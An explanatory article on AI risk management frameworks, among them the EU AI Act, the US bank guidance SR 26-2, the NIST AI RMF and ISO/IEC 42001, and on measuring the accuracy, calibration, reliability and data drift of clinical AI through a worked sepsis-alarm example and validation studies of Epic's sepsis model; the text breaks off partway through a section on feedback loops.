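# Risk management frameworks for the accuracy, performance and reliability of AI in high-stakes uses

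## What AI risk frameworks are and what force they have

A risk framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a law, guidance document or standard that sets out how an organisation should identify, assess, control and review the risks of an AI system. Lawmakers, regulators and standards bodies have all written such frameworks, which cover harms ranging from discrimination to leaks of personal data. One of the most obvious is that a system gives wrong answers, either from the start or after working well at first, in a setting where an error can damage someone's health or lose them their savings.

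Suppose a hospital is about to install an alarm for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. A computer model reads each patient's vital signs and blood results and alerts a nurse when the pattern looks like sepsis. The alarm would screen 6,000 admissions a year, and 300 of those patients (5%, or 25 a month) have sepsis. In tests it flagged 80% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and left 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). At those rates it would catch 240 cases a year, miss 60, and raise 570 false alarms among the 5,700 patients without sepsis. The testers thought that was good enough. Someone at the hospital must now decide whether to switch the alarm on and how staff would notice if it later stopped working.

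The way developers build such a model explains why the second problem is hard. They start with records from several years of admissions, each containing the measurements taken at the time and a label added later for whether the patient turned out to have sepsis. They set aside part of the records, perhaps a fifth. On the rest, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the labels. A flexible enough model can memorise those records, including their quirks, and would then do well on them but badly on new patients. So the developers test it on the records they set aside, which is where the 80% and the 90% come from.

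A held-out test of this kind measures how the model performs on patients from the same pool as those it learned from, but the hospital wants to know how it will perform on next year's patients on its own wards. The held-out records share their hospitals, laboratory machines and note-taking habits with the training records, so a pattern peculiar to that time and place improves the test result and may be useless later. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), for US banks, lists "out-of-time" testing, on records from a different period, alongside ordinary held-out testing. Such testing can reduce the problem but not remove it, because next year's records do not exist yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a similar reason for treating AI differently from ordinary software: the data behind a model can change over time, "sometimes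 significantly and unexpectedly", and the model's behaviour changes in ways that are hard to understand.

### Four kinds of framework and one cycle

Risk frameworks are largely attempts to manage that gap, and they differ most in what happens to an organisation that ignores them. The European Union's AI Act is binding law. SR 26-2, the American bank guidance just mentioned, is supervisory, meaning that it describes what the officials who inspect banks regard as sound practice. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is a certifiable standard, so an organisation can pay an outside auditor to check whether it meets the standard and issue a certificate. A companion document, ISO/IEC 23894, offers guidance on AI risk but no certification.

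The frameworks use different terms but describe much the same repeating process. Risk managers used it long before AI, and ISO 31000, the general risk standard on which ISO/IEC 23894 builds, describes it for organisations of every kind. For the sepsis alarm, it would run roughly as follows.

| Step | What the hospital does | NIST AI RMF | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Lists what could go wrong, such as a new blood analyser that shifts the readings | Map | Model purpose, assumptions and limitations |
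| Assess | Estimates how many of the 300 yearly cases the alarm would then miss | Measure | Inherent risk, materiality, validation |
| Treat | Keeps the nurses' existing checks, or limits the alarm to certain wards | Manage | Limits on use, other controls |
| Monitor | Compares alarms with final diagnoses | Measure, Manage | Ongoing monitoring, outcomes analysis |
| Review | Decides whether to keep, refit or withdraw the alarm | Manage, Govern | Adjustment, recalibration, redevelopment |

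The match is inexact in places. NIST's fourth function, Govern, belongs to every row because it covers an organisation's policies and lines of responsibility, while an organisation can apply Map, Measure and Manage to one system at one stage of its life. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires the loop. The developer of a high-risk system must manage risk continuously throughout the system's life and update the assessment with what it learns from the system's use. In practice, organisations record much of this work in a risk register, a running list of what might go wrong and who is dealing with it.

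### Binding law: the EU AI Act

The Act divides its duties between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service, and deployers, which use them. The company that sells the sepsis alarm is a provider and the hospital is a deployer, though a hospital that built its own alarm would be both. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers outside the EU that place systems on the EU market. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices. Breaching those duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for practices that the Act bans.

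Most of that force is not yet in effect. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law came into force on 27 July and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The alarm would probably fall under the 2028 deadline, since software that helps to diagnose patients usually counts as a medical device.

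Lawmakers gave the lack of technical standards as the main reason for the delay. The Act sets general requirements, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" for high-risk systems, and relies on European standards bodies to turn them into something a developer can test against. A provider that follows such a "harmonised" standard can presume that it has met the corresponding part of the law. Without one, it has to guess what an inspector will accept as appropriate. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the delay as a way to have standards and support measures in place first. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* also cites a shortage of "notified bodies", the outside organisations that governments designate to assess certain products before sale.

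Adam Leon Smith, who writes on AI standards, attributed the delay in the standards to the complexity of the work, a tight timetable, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the need for consensus in a large and varied committee. According to the CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, several of the standards were not expected before April 2027, and some governments wanted parts of the Act frozen until they arrived. The European Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, and if they arrive in April 2027, developers of stand-alone systems will have under eight months to work with them. As a fallback, the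 Commission planned to issue its own non-binding guidelines.

The EU AI Act also leaves a gap for older systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is subject to them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives sellers some reason to release early and change little, which is awkward for a medical model that may need refitting as its patient population changes.

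### Supervisory guidance: SR 26-2

American bank regulators worried about faulty models long before they worried about AI. Banks use statistical models to price loans and detect fraud, and from April 2011 the regulators' main guidance on the risks of these models was a letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

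SR 26-2 has no direct legal force, and it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". It says that validation "generally occurs" before a model's first use, where a rule would require it. It also allows for an urgent business need to use a model before validation, in which case a bank might limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Under a footnote to the sentence about criticism, supervisors may still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an unvalidated credit model therefore cannot criticize the bank simply for departing from SR 26-2, but can still act by showing that the lack of validation amounts to an unsafe practice. That is harder to show, and it may become clear only after losses.

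On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its bank examiners a similarly restrained framework, mainly for generative AI and agents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks, but it does show them what examiners may look at.

### Voluntary and certifiable frameworks

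NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF in 2023 for organisations of any size and in any sector. The first part describes the risks and lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, beginning with "valid and reliable". The second part contains the four functions, which NIST divides into categories and subcategories. A separate Playbook offers suggestions. Nobody enforces the framework. NIST is now revising it, partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those topics bears on accuracy or reliability. No new version had appeared by early December 2026, so version 1.0 is still current.

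ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is voluntary, but an organisation that wants a certificate must satisfy an auditor that it meets the standard's requirements. The auditor certifies the organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. A certificate would give the hospital some assurance that the alarm's seller has a process for setting and checking targets, but no assurance that the alarm catches 80% of sepsis cases on the hospital's wards.

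Texts like these can still gain force through contracts. A hospital does not have to wait until 2028 to refuse to buy an alarm from a seller who cannot show how the model was tested. IAPP's *The EU AI Act deadline moved. Vendor questionnaires will not* argues that sellers outside the EU may first feel pressure from the AI Act through a buyer who wants enough evidence to justify buying, monitoring and renewing the system.

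### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", so readers will see the new term in recent US documents. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the order's term covers everything under the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, such as a sepsis alarm.

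The order changes the wording of new official communications but does not alter existing statutes, regulations or contracts, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). For now, the two vocabularies overlap. NIST's long-standing topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". Wiley Rein's lawyers expect some friction if federal language diverges from that of state laws and international standards, which still use the term "AI".

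### Rules or principles

When the European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, it considered a voluntary labelling scheme but chose legal duties for high-risk systems, on the ground that these would better protect people's safety and rights and give authorities something to enforce. The hospital's sepsis alarm illustrates the reasoning. Its seller earns money when the alarm goes live, and the 60 patients a year whose sepsis it misses have no say in how carefully anyone tested it. A voluntary scheme binds only the sellers who sign up, so it misses careless ones who don't. People who favour binding rules therefore see the postponement as a loss. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reports that civil society groups warned the postponement weakens safeguards for the systems that carry the most risk. It also reports that the public register of high-risk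 systems, where companies are supposed to enter their systems before switching them on, would not open until the second half of 2027.

American bank regulators argue against uniform rules because banks differ. SR 26-2 says that the same model can carry different risks at two banks, so a practice that works at one may be "inappropriate and ineffective" at the other, and that a uniform rule would have small banks doing the paperwork of large ones. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had to explain in 2025 that its older guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some people had read it as a requirement. The OCC also expects its November framework to change as the technology does, and an agency can revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Kratsios made a broader version of the case to the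 UN Security Council in September 2026, when he argued against new international governance structures that might constrain innovation. The EU's trouble with its standards gives the regulators' argument some support, since lawmakers there set a date for duties before anyone had worked out how to test them. It gives less support to the idea that principles are enough on their own, and even SR 26-2 relies, in its footnote, on the power to punish unsafe banking.

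## Accuracy, performance and reliability

Risk frameworks use separate terms for several properties that people call "performance". A sepsis alarm, for example, can be accurate when a hospital buys it and miss most cases a year later, or work well for years in one hospital and badly in another. The definitions in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, come from international standards.

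| Term | Meaning | Question for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Closeness of results to the true values, or to "the values accepted as being true" | How often does it agree with the final diagnosis? |
| Reliability | Ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time under given conditions | Will it keep working on these wards for the next year? |
| Robustness | Ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | Does it still work with another blood analyser? |
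| Validation | Confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific use | Is it good enough for nurses to act on? |

No single blood test can establish whether a patient had sepsis, so researchers apply a rule that combines, for example, orders for antibiotics with signs of organ damage. They accept the results of that rule as the ground truth, the correct answers against which they score the alarm.

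The AI RMF treats "valid and reliable" as the base for every other quality of a trustworthy system. NIST wants developers to pair each accuracy figure with a realistic test set and a description of the test method, and to consider how well people and the system work together. It also warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. For example, if doctors at one hospital order a lactate test mainly when they suspect sepsis, treating the order as a warning sign will make a model more accurate there but less accurate at a hospital that tests everyone.

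Ordinary software has "functional correctness" when it returns the right results, so a payroll program that gets one salary in ten wrong has a bug. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, loosens this definition because such systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances" (quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*). A sepsis model that misses one case in five may be working as its developers intended, so someone has to measure how often it is wrong and decide how much error is tolerable. The standard lists robustness separately from correctness (ISO, 2023), and a new edition is in draft.

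Article 15 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must also declare the levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. The article does not use the word "reliability", though consistent performance over a system's life is close to it in meaning.

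appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define accuracy or robustness either. An explanatory passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level of each to a system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists the choice of accuracy thresholds among the questions that need a judgement about context rather than a yes-or-no check.

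### Measuring the sepsis alarm

Over a year of 6,000 admissions, the alarm gives these results.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 240 | 570 | 810 |
| No alarm | 60 | 5,130 | 5,190 |
| Total | 300 | 5,700 | 6,000 |

In everyday usage, accuracy is the share of all patients that a system classifies correctly. The alarm is right about 240 patients with sepsis and 5,130 without, or 89.5% of the 6,000 patients. An alarm that never fires would score 95%, because it would be right about all 5,700 patients without sepsis, but it would miss every patient who has it. Because only one patient in twenty has sepsis, accuracy in this sense mostly reflects how well a system classifies patients who do not have it.

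Of the 810 alarms, 240 are right, so the alarm's positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is 29.6%. Nurses would check between three and four patients for each real case. This share depends heavily on how common sepsis is among the patients. If the hospital moved the alarm to a site where only 1% of 6,000 admissions had sepsis, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would catch 48 cases and raise 594 false alarms. Only 7.5% of its alarms would then be right, while its plain accuracy would rise slightly, to 89.9%.

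A third choice is the threshold. The model gives each patient a score, and the alarm fires when the score passes the threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, so one model can have many pairs of sensitivity and specificity. Researchers often summarise these pairs with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, used AUROC to compare studies because it does not depend on a threshold, but they note that for the same reason it gives an incomplete picture of a model in practice. A hospital cannot work out from the AUROC alone how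 many alarms its nurses will hear.

A rule that an alarm must be "90% accurate" is therefore almost meaningless, because a disconnected alarm passes it while the alarm in the table narrowly fails. The rule becomes meaningful when it specifies a metric, a population and a threshold, such as 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity among adult admissions at the score the hospital will use.

Some models also state a probability. Calibration is the match between those probabilities and what happens, so that of all the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to have sepsis. Suppose the alarm displayed a 60% risk for each of the 810 patients it flagged. Only 29.6% of them had sepsis, so it would overstate the risk twofold, and doctors who believed it might give antibiotics too readily. The AUROC would not reveal this, because halving every probability leaves the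 patients in the same order. To measure calibration, researchers sort patients into groups by predicted risk and compare the average prediction p with the observed rate o in each group. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |p_g − o_g|

where n_g is the number of patients in group g and n is the total.

Averages can also hide large differences between groups of patients. If 200 of the 300 patients with sepsis were over 65, and the alarm caught 180 of them but only 60 of the 100 younger patients, its sensitivity would be 80% overall, but 90% for the older group and 60% for the younger. NIST says that accuracy measurements "may include" results broken down by group.

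### Adding time and conditions

An accuracy test covers one set of patients over one period. A claim of reliability has to say how long the system will work, under what conditions, and what counts as a failure. Engineers have a simple formula for equipment that fails at random. Suppose that a working device has the same chance of failing in the next hour however old it is. If λ is its failure rate, the probability R that it is still working falls at the rate dR/dt = −λR, and the chance that it gets through a time t without failing is

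R(t) = exp(−λt)

If the server that runs the alarm fails on average once every two years, λ is 0.5 a year, and the chance of a full year without failure is exp(−0.5), or about 61%. With a second server, if the two fail independently, the chance that both fail within the year is 39% of 39%, or about 15%.

The formula describes the model on the server poorly. If every missed case counts as a failure, the alarm fails about five times a month, and the chance of a month without failure is exp(−5), under 1%. It would be more sensible for a hospital to count the model as failed when its sensitivity drops below an agreed minimum. But such failures do not occur at a constant rate, because a model does not wear out as a disk drive does. It may work steadily until the laboratory replaces a blood analyser, then suddenly get worse.

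The formula's other reassuring result, that spare equipment helps, depends on failures being independent. A sepsis model with fixed internal numbers returns the same score every time for the same readings, so if it misses a patient whose temperature stays normal, a copy on another server will miss the same patient. Two alarms that each missed 20% of cases independently would both miss only 4%, or 12 patients a year. Two copies of the same alarm would miss 60, as many as one alarm alone. Engineers call such failures systematic because they come from the design or the data and recur whenever the same conditions do, at every hospital that runs the model.

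Article 15 mentions "technical redundancy" as a way to achieve robustness. A backup copy of a model helps when a server fails, but it has the same flaws as the original. Only a check that makes different mistakes, such as a nurse's own examination, guards against those flaws. According to ISO, AI systems do not always give the same output for the same input. Chatbots that choose words partly at random are one example. Asking such a chatbot twice may catch a random error, but it is much less likely to catch an error the chatbot learned in training.

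### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In its documents for customers, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They tested the model on records of about 38,500 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of these stays, and the model predicted it with an AUROC of 0.63.

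Fierce Healthcare reported that at the threshold the hospitals used, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. These rates imply an accuracy of about 80%, while a model that never issued an alert would have been 93% accurate.

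In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy to the definition of sepsis that Epic used as ground truth. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model's predictions could be counted as correct for patients whom doctors had already identified. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though its analysis wasn't wrong.

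Later work supports this explanation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe two earlier studies of the same version. One used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. The other found an AUROC of 0.62, which fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when it counted only the predictions made before treatment began.

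Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before they use the model. It said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, whereas ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. It also said customers could see the full formula. Epic was right that a higher threshold reduces false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed more than two-thirds of the cases. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUROC, so Epic's reply does not explain why the AUROC fell from at least 0.76 to 0.63.

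The researchers and Epic also drew opposite conclusions from the same 183 patients, whose sepsis the model flagged and doctors had not treated in time. The researchers noted that these were only 7% of the sepsis cases. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic described them as patients the hospital might otherwise have missed. Both descriptions are fair, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model would also want to know that it flagged about 38 patients for each of the 183.

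Epic's sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. A 2023 study of nine hospitals found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from very sick patients' other problems. A review by Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, and the model fell below Epic's range at every site. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that hospitals can fit the current sepsis model to their own data.

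Epic's current sepsis prediction model, version 2, released in 2022, is better than version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, each of which had fitted version 2 to its own past patients. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which ran silently in the background on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

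Alerts from version 2 were already live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis, which would inflate the model's measured accuracy. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so the effect was probably small. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

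### Does a declared figure protect users?

Epic's experience offers some support for the duty to declare accuracy. The Michigan result was striking because it contradicted the range Epic had published. If a hospital buys an alarm with a declared sensitivity of 80% and measures 60%, it can complain to the seller, and a regulator has a specific figure to check. Article 15 also requires the figures to appear in the instructions for use, where staff at any hospital using the system can find them. Sellers who know that buyers can check a figure have a reason to test properly before publishing it.

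The protection is weaker than it looks because the seller chooses what to measure. The maker of the sepsis alarm could truthfully declare an accuracy of 89.5%, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from that figure. An inspector could object by citing the word "relevant" in Article 15 or the recital's call for information free of "misunderstandings or misleading" statements. But the article does not list acceptable metrics, and it leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

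The same metric can give different results depending on which patients are included. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 on 198,494 visits to a Massachusetts hospital group and found an AUROC of 0.89. In about 68% of those visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a dangerous infection. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.75. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful to a ward nurse.

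Exclusions can have a similar effect. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count was not yet available. This excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model's 60% sensitivity there applies only to the other 70%, so it gave a usable early warning for only about 42% of all patients with sepsis. The researchers report the exclusion, but a one-line declaration might omit it.

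Measured performance also depends on the choice of ground truth. When Dutta's team scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.85 under one used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one the hospitals had used to train the model, and 0.94 under one used for US hospital quality reporting. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. On a measure that gives more weight to how many alerts are right, the model scored best under the training definition instead. Calibration was poor under all three. Under the training definition, the average calibration error was five percentage points, when only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis.

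A model's measured accuracy can depend on whether it is scored once per hospital visit or at each prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a model both ways on 31,951 hospital visits around Boston. They first used the usual method of giving each visit one score, which was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then checked hour by hour whether the model predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

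Dutta's team found a smaller gap, with a score of 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight hours. It tested a version trained on local data, while Tuttle's team tested the general version. The size of the drop therefore seems to depend on the version and the method, but a buyer who saw only the 0.86 would not know to expect a drop.

Tuttle and colleagues also found large differences by age. At one threshold, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the younger patients without sepsis but 32% of the older ones. Its overall specificity of 88% describes neither group well, and a hospital with mostly elderly patients would get far more false alarms than it would expect from that figure.

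A useful declaration would therefore give several metrics, including calibration and results by group, and would state the threshold, the patients included and excluded, the definition of sepsis and the unit of counting. Even then, it would describe performance only at the seller's test sites. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, even though each had fitted the model to its own patients. Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25. In the study, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems, so each hospital has to measure the result on its own wards.

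## Concept drift and other changes in the data

A hospital's test of the sepsis alarm on its own wards can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the mix of patients changes, doctors adopt new treatments and staff start recording readings differently. Researchers call these changes drift and define them in terms of probability.

Let X stand for the readings the alarm receives about a patient, such as temperature, pulse and blood results, and let Y stand for the correct answer, sepsis or no sepsis. The joint distribution P(X,Y) is the probability of each combination of readings and answer. It is the product of two parts:

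P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X)

P(X) is how common each set of readings is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of sepsis in a patient with those readings. During training, a model estimates P(Y|X) from old records.

Data drift is a change in P(X). If the hospital opens a ward for elderly patients, the alarm will receive more readings that show poor kidney function, but a patient with given readings is as likely to have sepsis as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same readings indicate a different risk of sepsis. In prior shift, also called label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Sepsis becomes more or less common, but the distribution of readings within each group, patients with sepsis and patients without it, does not change.

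These types overlap. When sepsis becomes rarer, a worrying set of readings is more often a false alarm, so prior shift changes P(Y|X) too. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. If the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), then for any set of readings

new odds of sepsis = old odds × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

If the share of admissions with sepsis falls from 5% to 2%, the factor in brackets is (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.05/0.95), or about 0.39. A patient whose readings used to imply a 30% risk now has a risk of about 14%. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can use this formula to correct the model's probabilities, but other kinds of concept drift can't be corrected so simply.

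Writers define types of drift differently. Many call a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift", according to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023). *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. A hospital whose supplier reports "no concept drift" should therefore ask which distribution the supplier measured.

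Drift also varies in speed and pattern. It is sudden when the laboratory replaces its blood analyser overnight. In gradual drift, old and new conditions coexist for a time, as when one ward after another adopts a new treatment. Incremental drift is a smooth change, such as the slow ageing of the local population. Recurring drift is a return to earlier conditions, as when chest infections rise again each winter.

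*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) does not count predictable cycles as drift, since a model can learn that winters differ from summers. But it can learn this only from records that cover a whole year. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained the same neural network on weather records from Basel, once with a full year of data and once with only three months. The network trained on three months of data had higher error peaks, and its errors varied more with the seasons.

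### Two cases on the sepsis alarm

Suppose that vaccination and better care at home cut the share of admissions with sepsis from 5% to 2%, and that patients with and without sepsis otherwise look the same. The alarm's sensitivity and specificity do not change, but the share of alarms that are right falls from 29.6% to 14.0%, because there are fewer real cases to find and slightly more patients who can set off a false alarm.

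Suppose instead that sepsis stays just as common, but specialists start to prescribe a drug that reduces inflammation. Some patients who take it develop sepsis without a high temperature or abnormal blood counts, so the alarm's sensitivity falls to 60%.

| | At release | Prevalence falls to 2% | Sensitivity falls to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases a year | 300 | 120 | 300 |
| Cases caught | 240 | 96 | 180 |
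| Cases missed | 60 | 24 | 120 |
| False alarms | 570 | 588 | 570 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 29.6% | 14.0% | 24.0% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89.5% | 89.8% | 88.5% |

The fall in prevalence would be a nuisance, and nurses would soon notice it. They would check about seven patients for each real case, up from between three and four, and might start to ignore the alarm. The hospital could raise the threshold or correct the displayed risks.

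The new drug does more harm, and its effect is harder to notice. The alarm misses 60 more cases a year, but the number of alarms falls only from 810 to 750, a drop of about five a month from 67, which could easily be chance. The affected patients make up 1% of admissions, so the hospital-wide average temperature and blood count would barely move, and a statistical check on the inputs would probably find nothing. Staff would find the problem only by comparing alarms with final diagnoses, and even then they would have to distinguish ten missed cases a month from the usual five.

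### Broken feeds and changed models

A model's performance can also decline when the patients have not changed. If a software update makes the laboratory system send one blood result in a different unit, the alarm will give wrong results for patients who are no different from last month's. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a guide to AI ethics policy for smaller medical companies, lists such faults under "data integrity", separately from data drift and concept drift. The hospital should repair the data feed, because retraining on the faulty values would build the error into the model.

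The supplier may also have installed a new version of the model, which companies that host models on their own servers can do without telling anyone. The hospital can test for this by keeping a set of old patient records and running them through the alarm again. If a model that should be fixed gives different scores for the same readings, the software has changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a similar check for AI "judges", models that grade the output of other clinical AI, but notes that old cases cannot show whether a judge is still reliable on today's patients.

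Drift and faulty data can be hard to separate. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in live clinical use for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One was a sepsis alert that made 410,000 predictions for about 26,000 patients. Its AUROC was 0.80 in validation, 0.79 in the first six months of use and 0.75 after that. Its calibration worsened sooner. The calibration slope, which is 1 when actual risk rises in step with predicted risk and lower when the predictions are too extreme, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69 over the same periods.

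Kopanitsa found that calibration got worse as more inputs were missing or late, while changes in patient demographics made little difference. In the sepsis alert, many of the missing inputs were recent vital signs, or blood results that the laboratory had not finished when the alert ran. The study shows an association and cannot prove that missing or late inputs made calibration worse. If they did, a hospital in this position might gain more from faster data entry than from a new model.

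### Drift that the system causes itself

A sepsis alarm is meant to prompt doctors and nurses to act, and their actions change which patients develop sepsis. Suppose that doctors treat half of the 240 patients it catches early enough to prevent the organ damage that counts as sepsis. The hospital's records will then show only 180 cases, 120 with an alarm and 60 without. The alarm will appear much less accurate because it helped prevent the other 120 cases. An analyst who compares the alarms with the final diagnoses will calculate a sensitivity of 67% instead of 80%, and will find that 14.8% of the alarms were right instead of 29.6%.

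*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a "victim of its own success" when doctors act on its alerts and prevent the outcomes it predicted, which makes correct alerts look wrong. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose real performance stayed constant while doctors increasingly acted on its alerts. When the probability of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the measured share of correct alerts was off by about 65%.

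They also derive a correction. If the model affects patients only through its alerts, then

true share of correct alerts = measured share − (effect of the model on the outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

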